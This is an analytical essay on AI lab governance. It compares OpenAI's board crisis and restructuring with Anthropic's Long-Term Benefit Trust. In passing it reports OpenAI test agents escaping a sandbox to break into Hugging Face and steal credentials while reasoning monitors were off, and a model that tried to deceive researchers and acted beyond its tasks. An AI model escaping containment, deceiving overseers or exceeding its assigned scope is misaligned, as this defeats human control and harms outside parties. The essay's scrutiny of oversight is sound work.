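Safety seems to have mattered indirectly. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and listed Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. A charity's board can't enforce a safety policy if it can't rely on what managers tell it, so a loss of trust over safety reviews is a safety problem even when no product has hurt anyone. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk's side, similarly said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review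 and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the facts Musk's lawyers hoped to prove (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Still, nobody in these accounts identifies a public safety commitment that OpenAI had broken. Its main promises at the time were the White House commitments of July 2023, which required testing and public reports but not approval from an internal safety board. Skipping that board would therefore have broken only a company procedure. The crisis does not show whether OpenAI kept its commitments, but it is relevant to whether the charity could have enforced them.

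Two kinds of documents could settle how much safety mattered in the directors' decision. The directors' messages from the weeks before the vote would show whether they discussed safety reviews or mainly Altman's treatment of his colleagues. The safety board's records would show whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. WilmerHale may have seen both, so the lack of a full report is especially frustrating.

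### Too little power, or power badly used?

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last. One explanation is that legal control gives little power to a board that depends on other people for staff, money and information. Another is that this board made avoidable mistakes.

There is plenty of evidence that the board made mistakes. WilmerHale found that it acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board also failed to foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". His memo suggested several people the directors could question, but he didn't know whether anyone had questioned them, and he hadn't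 checked Murati's claims with the people involved.

The directors then failed to win support for the dismissal. They gave the public one sentence about Altman's candour and no evidence. They also chose Murati as interim chief executive, and she immediately began working to reverse their decision. She had complained about Altman's management herself, but she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If she had publicly backed the dismissal and explained why, some of the staff might have accepted it.

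Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid, though. A full inquiry would have alerted Altman, who needed to win over only one of the four directors to keep his job. The board couldn't easily warn Microsoft either, because Microsoft might have told him. Directors will struggle to openly investigate a chief executive they rely on for information. The board's haste and secrecy came partly from its weak position, so the two explanations aren't completely separate.

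Once the dismissal was public, the directors had almost nothing to bargain with. More than nine in ten employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that his company was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft had no vote, but its job offer made the employees' threat believable, because 700 people would have been much less likely to resign at once without somewhere to go together.

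Microsoft's offer also changed the likely consequences of the board holding firm. In Weiss's example of an investor threatening a public-spirited company, the company closes if it refuses, and society gets nothing. If OpenAI's board had refused, most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work without any charity in control.

Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped dangerous work, but much less if that work was about to resume at Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter for this reason, and told the jury that she expected Microsoft to care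 even less about safety. A board that cared only about the public could have agreed to bring Altman back for the same reason, so his return doesn't prove that the profit motive overrode the charity's mission.

We also don't know how much of the revolt was spontaneous. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Altman has said he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on Farrow and Marantz's article, Zvi says their reporting gives a different account. If Altman organised the resistance himself, the board might have limited the damage by having its evidence and a willing successor ready before he started making calls.

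Knowing why the employees signed would help us decide between the two explanations. Better preparation might have worked if most of them signed because the board wouldn't explain itself, but even a careful board might have lost if they signed to protect the share sale or out of loyalty to Altman. Murati, Sutskever and Campbell later said they had feared the company would fall apart, and Sutskever denied worrying about his own equity. But three people's accounts can't establish why 700 signed, and few would volunteer that they had signed for the money. Private messages from that weekend would be better evidence.

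An even better test would be a second dismissal in which a charity's board published its evidence, secured alternative funding and had a successor the staff respected. If the employees still threatened to leave together, we could be more confident that legal control is weak no matter who uses it. No AI developer has had such a case.

Nonprofit control does not explain everything that happened. Nvidia, an ordinary listed company, reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on November 23, 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned. Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026) places this in a longer history of boardroom upheavals at major companies. The cases are only loosely similar, since Huang left over reports about his personal conduct, but an ordinary company's board can also find that it needs a founder more than it expected.

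### Did the charity's board block releases?

If boards that answer to a charity block or delay more releases than boards that shareholders elect, OpenAI before the crisis should provide the clearest examples. It had a purely charitable mission, independent directors without equity, and no investor who could outvote the board. Yet none of the former directors' accounts describes the board stopping or delaying a model. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the directors say they often lacked the information they would have needed to intervene. McCauley testified that the structure could resist investor pressure only if managers kept the board informed.

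The dismissal suggests that nonprofit control changed what the board was willing to do. Directors chosen by investors would have been unlikely to remove a successful chief executive just before a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, at least without consulting those investors. The charity's directors did, which supports the view that a board insulated from shareholders has more freedom. But they used that freedom to change the company's leadership, not to improve a model's safeguards.

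We can't infer from a single case how often charities lose such confrontations. If charity boards got their way in nine disputes out of ten and settled those nine privately, the public would hear mainly about the tenth and might conclude that nonprofit control never works. People could also overestimate nonprofit control, because managers may have ignored the board on many smaller matters that never reached the press. We also can't rerun November 2023 with a richer charity, a second supplier of computing power or a less popular chief executive to see which would have changed the result.

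The crisis also changed the board that would handle any later dispute. Campbell told the jury that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The new directors had also seen what happened to directors who challenged Altman, which may have made them slower to challenge him. But when OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings, it also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could help the board check allegations. In 2023, the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo reached the directors through one executive's screenshots, and a second source inside the company might have told them whether it was true.

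## OpenAI before and after its 2025 restructuring

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The charity, which had directly managed the business, kept narrower powers. The chief executive, the charity and the products stayed the same, so comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after that date avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. If corporate structure protects safety commitments, OpenAI should have kept them less reliably once the charity's control weakened.

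### From the first plan to the final terms

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the charity would have lost control of the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC). The charity would have spent its money on health care, education and science, and its only influence over the PBC would have been as a minority shareholder.

OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the charity would keep control of the new PBC. This followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*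 (2025). *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware issued a statement with very similar terms. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure, the first plan and the outcome. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged both officials to block the restructuring. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

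| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Charity's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorney general oversight | Yes, through the charity | No | Yes, over the charity's powers and the 20 concessions |
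| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI grows enough |

OpenAI's reversal was an effect of its legal form. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity owned the business. No official had similar power over xAI, which gave up its benefit corporation status without outsiders noticing. But the attorneys general were protecting OpenAI's structure, and we still need to know whether that structure protects safety commitments.

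### The Foundation's powers

Under the California memorandum, the board of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares, which the board can give up. It would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. The memorandum doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

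Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can't appoint directors but can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. If later share sales cut its stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. Shareholders could therefore remove a director for being cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

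Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's charter is much stricter on safety and security issues, where directors must consider only the mission and not what stockholders stand to gain or lose. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar language from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so this duty sets OpenAI apart more than its mission does.

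That duty covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, but its extent is unclear because OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety and security issue. Releasing a model without enough testing would surely count, but lobbying against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general should have explicitly included lobbying.

The SSC can require safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it could stop a model that fully complied with the company's Preparedness Framework. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

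According to the memorandum, the approval right continues existing practice. The charity no longer directly manages the business as a whole, but it kept its power over releases. The restructuring therefore probably affected release decisions less than the change in legal form suggests. Any harm would more likely come indirectly, for example if investors gained influence over budgets, staffing or the choice of directors.

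The Foundation's main weakness is that most of its directors also run the company they are supposed to supervise. In October 2025 every Foundation director also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the SSC. The attorneys general required Kolter to stay off that board, but he can attend its meetings and receives its papers. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The Foundation also had a year to have a second director who served only on its own board.

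It met that deadline, but nine of its eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal. To dismiss the PBC's board by majority vote, the Foundation would need at least four of those nine to vote against a board they sit on.

The Foundation also gains financially when OpenAI grows. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing, and it will receive extra shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. By December 2026 it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, directors are not allowed to consider this money in safety decisions. But Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the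 prospect of extra shares could bias the SSC towards speed.

### Delayed and cancelled releases

The SSC has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that managers had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

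Kolter's testimony about delays is the best evidence so far that a mission-bound structure can affect a developer's decisions. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 described no such delays. But a request that delayed OpenAI by a week would be much weaker evidence than one that delayed it by three months. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has never asked for a major sacrifice.

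The board resolution on the SSC's authority dates from September 2024, about 13 months before the restructuring and 20 months before Kolter testified. Both delays may therefore have happened under the old structure, in which case they would not be evidence of how the new one works.

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

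The decision is harder to credit to the Foundation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes it to concerns that researchers raised during testing. The SSC has the final say on releases, according to Syzov's Ukrainian report on OpenAI's board (2026), but it had no need to step in if managers had already decided to cancel the release.

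An ordinary company might have cancelled the model too. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. Less than a month before the cancellation, the Australian government had alleged that an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare platform. Another such incident could have been very expensive for any company, whatever its directors' duties.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

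On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, took part in the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

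*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. On June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. It has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

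OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. By September the company hadn't said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. When Syzov wrote about the board that month, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent incidents.

This suggests a gap in the Foundation's oversight. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The SSC can also review safety practices during development, but part-time directors can't act on warnings they never receive, a problem OpenAI's board also had in 2023. This doesn't show that OpenAI's directors put profit ahead of safety, because staff made the decisions we know about.

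Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their agents had hacked outside organisations. These companies have different legal forms, none of which prevented such incidents. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's as the most serious, but the severity could be due to its models' abilities or how it tested them as much as to its governance.

OpenAI's response delayed its own training, at least briefly. It made a preliminary finding that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some training and testing. On August 18 it announced new safeguards and said it would update the framework and train more slowly in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain's account doesn't mention any order from the SSC to slow down, so managers may have made the decision themselves.

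On September 9 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who made it. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

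Christiano's appointment gave the committee a director with the expertise to question OpenAI's technical staff and little apparent reason to reassure the public. It also gave the Foundation a second director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Delaware asked for two directors outside the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano satisfies the requirement but says the timing was closer to public relations than good governance.

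### Four kinds of commitment before and after

We first compare testing before release. Some of the allegations about OpenAI's safety reviews before the 2023 crisis emerged only in court, years later. Similar lapses after October 2025 probably wouldn't be public yet, so a lack of reports doesn't show that testing has improved.

OpenAI has faced complaints about missing safety reports both before and after its restructuring. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests, and told *TechCrunch* that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss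 of control. Critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking the same California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The 2026 allegation is more serious because it concerns one of OpenAI's most capable models and a specific promise. But by then, California's Senate Bill 53 had made following a published framework a legal duty. A count of alleged violations of that law would show none before it existed, even if OpenAI's conduct had been the same throughout.

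Outside testers may have gained better access since the restructuring. Before the restructuring, OpenAI had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models. In November 2026 it added a pilot scheme with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure on-site environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

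Altman had pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The pilot appears much more restrictive, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase, so the company could still keep the promise. The pledge also suggests that competition can sometimes raise safety standards, since Altman was matching a rival.

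OpenAI's framework became more flexible before the restructuring. The Preparedness Framework in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025, when the charity still had full control, and included a clause about adjusting safeguards in response to competitors. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and identifies the differences below.

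| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | Stop further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent responsibility |
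| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The new framework is narrower than the old document but didn't replace it. OpenAI can face penalties under Senate Bill 53 for breaking the new framework, while the stricter promises in the old document remain voluntary. Lawyers at any company would be tempted to put less into a document that the state can enforce. The Foundation could have insisted on including the stricter promises in the new framework, but we don't know whether its directors discussed this.

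OpenAI may also have broken its promise to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and potentially update it. By September 2026, the framework had gone 17 months without an update and still didn't reflect the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI could have reviewed the text without changing it, so we can't tell whether it kept the promise.

The other problem is that OpenAI designated Astra as having Critical cyber capabilities without first updating its framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because it didn't yet specify safeguards for one. If the coalition has read the framework correctly, this is the clearest lapse after the restructuring. However, OpenAI had no earlier model at that level, so nobody knows whether the old structure would have handled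 it better.

These comparisons don't show a clear decline after October 2025. Outside access probably improved, and the complaints about safety reports and frameworks began before the restructuring.

### Two assessments of the first year

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much control the Foundation has. OpenAI says that the Foundation controls the for-profit business, "keeping our mission at the center", and that the PBC has the same mission. Kolter's testimony supports the claim that this control extends to releases.

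Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, checked OpenAI's record against the 20 concessions in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It found no definite breach, but it confirmed compliance with only five concessions, including the one on the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had found no sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three and partially compliant with one. One was uncertain, and two weren't yet due.

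The three potential breaches concern the mission-only duty, the Foundation's resources and directors' independence. On resources, the coalition found no evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety".

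Taylor has a point, because a charity doesn't need its own laboratory to supervise one. But the SSC's members are part-time directors who rely on the PBC's staff for technical advice. A few analysts working only for the committee could have asked why OpenAI was running tests without its usual monitors. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the PBC's staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks support, its own directors are partly responsible.

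Critics also disagree among themselves about whether the mission has changed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as dropping safety from the mission, but Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged. That promise refers to the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice says that mission includes the safe development and distribution of AGI, so removing the word probably has little legal effect.

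The memorandum requires the PBC to publish fully public reports showing progress on its mission at least once a year, and the first could have answered some of these questions. None had appeared by early September 2026, and none has come to light since. If the first report was due within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI appears to have missed the late October deadline. But the memorandum doesn't set an exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

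Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack and when it has delayed models. The memorandum doesn't specifically require either disclosure, so OpenAI could satisfy its wording with a report about medical research and charitable grants that doesn't help the public judge the Foundation's oversight.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

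Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later filed a lawsuit accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of enriching themselves by abandoning its charitable mission. When the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, he was seeking $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026).

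After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The Free Press Journal reports that the deadlines for suing were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that Musk planned to appeal.

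The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the restructuring was lawful or harmless. It does show how hard it is to challenge a charity that changes in stages, as OpenAI did over six years. A donor who sues early may have little evidence of harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. For the study of safety commitments, the trial was most useful for its testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

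A stock market listing could put more pressure on the Foundation's control. OpenAI filed paperwork for a possible listing in June 2026, becoming the third prominent AI company to move towards one that year, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The investment research company Sacra reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation above $1 trillion and that its finance chief told employees in August to expect a listing by 2027.

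In July two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their experience would be useful in an IPO. But Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are OpenAI customers, and important enough ones for OpenAI to profile on its website. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such relationships compromise a director's independence.

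The listing can't remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors unless the Foundation agrees. The PBC also generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. But selling shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake and make it easier for other shareholders to dismiss a director they considered too cautious. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual powers will also survive the listing.

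### Other changes at the same time

Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, about two months after the restructuring, and the EU's rules for advanced models were also coming into force. If OpenAI became more careful about publishing its framework or reporting incidents, the new laws could explain the improvement. They could also explain why it wrote a narrower framework. We can't isolate the effect of the restructuring by looking only at OpenAI, because the same laws would have applied under its old structure.

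OpenAI's models also became much more capable. A company can easily keep a promise to stop at the Critical level while its models are too weak to reach it. By August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached that level. More delays, incidents or broken promises after October 2025 could simply mean that the company faced harder decisions.

Outsiders were also watching more closely. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents in September. More scrutiny makes the later record look worse because it reveals lapses that might previously have stayed secret, but it also improves managers' conduct by giving them a reason to be careful.

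The pressure also began before October 28, 2025. Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for a year by then, and managers who needed her approval had good reason to avoid a safety scandal. If OpenAI was unusually careful during that year, any later decline in care would partly be a return to normal. The period before September 2024 might be a fairer baseline, but the SSC didn't yet have the authority that the board resolution gave it.

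By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, and their agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into outside systems. None of the three had just reduced a charity's control. OpenAI's weaker framework commitments and its trouble containing its models therefore look more like industry-wide problems than results of its restructuring.

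## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on paper and in use

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of Anthropic's board but doesn't run the company. Its trustees act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, so their public record consists largely of appointments and vacancies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can stop a model's release directly.

### The trust's powers

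Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock is worth almost nothing as an investment, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

That right grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It argued that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

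The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a majority of its shares changing hands. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene, but it isn't a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. If so, it probably does this through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors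 or replace them, and might have only days to do so.

The trustees don't have to put safety first either. Most trusts benefit particular people, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated goal. Its goal matches the company's, so the trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances profit, its public mission and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission.

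### Who chooses and supervises the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have elected their own successors. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the chief executive can't block an appointment.

Under an agreement with the company, the trustees can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues note that Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or when the burden would clearly far outweigh the benefit. The right is useful, since OpenAI's former directors complained that managers kept information from them. But the trustees still have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging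 Face, and an outsider would have had no reason to request the records of those signs.

Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. These parties have the most money to lose if the trustees are too cautious, and much less reason to sue them for being too lenient. By contrast, two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's charity.

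The designers provided three ways to change the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

The supermajority route is the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe. The required majority rises over time, on the theory that Anthropic will learn from experience and the stakes will grow. An entry in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, which an AI model checked against an earlier version of the charter, puts one threshold at 85% of the voting power, so holders of just over 15% could save the trust. The entry also describes an alternative that depends at least partly on 75% of the founders' voting stock. When loops examined the charter as amended in September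 2026, it no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

That agreement was secret at the time. It became public on October 26, when Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Four days earlier, Bilanz had called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed. That criticism was fair when it was published, though the filing has made most of it out of date. But Anthropic made its main safety promises, and revised some of them, while outsiders couldn't check how easily its shareholders could abolish the trust.

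### The founders' share

The stock market listing gave the founders a new source of power. Before it, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. This became the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A company called the Founder LLC holds it, and its members are Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The group leaves out Ben Mann, though Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

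Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say. If a majority of the founders can't agree on a vote, their Class F share splits in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' vote. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days.

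Rijo found that two irrevocable agreements also let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. These votes make no difference while the founders agree, but they might matter in a deadlock.

The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the four directors the trust elects, so we can't add the founders' power to the trust's. The table shows who has the final say on each matter.

| Matter | Who decides |
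|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Generally the trust |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders, through Class F |
| Proposals from shareholders | The founders, through Class F |
| Tied votes on the board | The chief executive, under the charter in force before the listing |
| Certain limited matters, including a dispute over a designated director | Employees, through Class E |

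Public investors elect no directors unless the founders deadlock or leave. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to abandon an expensive safety measure, but it also leaves public investors with no effective way to object if the founders abandon one themselves.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board, and exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board has made it easier for an executive to sit on a committee that would normally consist of independent directors.

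Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so an outsider would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company while the Class F share exists and the trust to take over afterwards.

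### Who wins a dispute over a designated director?

Anthropic gives Class E shares to employees other than the co-founders. The shares have no economic value, and employees can use them only on certain matters, including settling a dispute over a designated director.

If the trustees want to replace that director and the board's nominating committee objects, an employee vote can settle the dispute, so the trustees could lose if the staff sided with the committee. Under the general rule for the trust's seats, the trustees would win, because neither the committee nor the Founder LLC has a vote on those seats. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

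The trust's majority is only four to three. If the designated director holds one of its four seats and the trustees can't replace that person, they can count on only three of the seven directors. The committee that objected would include Daniela Amodei, whose brother is the chief executive the board supervises.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests how such a vote might go. More than nine in ten employees there demanded Sam Altman's return, although the directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Anthropic's staff might be more divided, especially if the trustees published their reasons. But employees generally know their executives much better than they know the trustees, and many would lose money if the company slowed down.

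An employee vote could also protect safety. Staff see how a company tests its models, and they might defend a cautious director against trustees who had become too relaxed. But the voters will mostly be people who have stayed loyal to the company. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so a researcher who quit over safety and went to a rival would have no vote.

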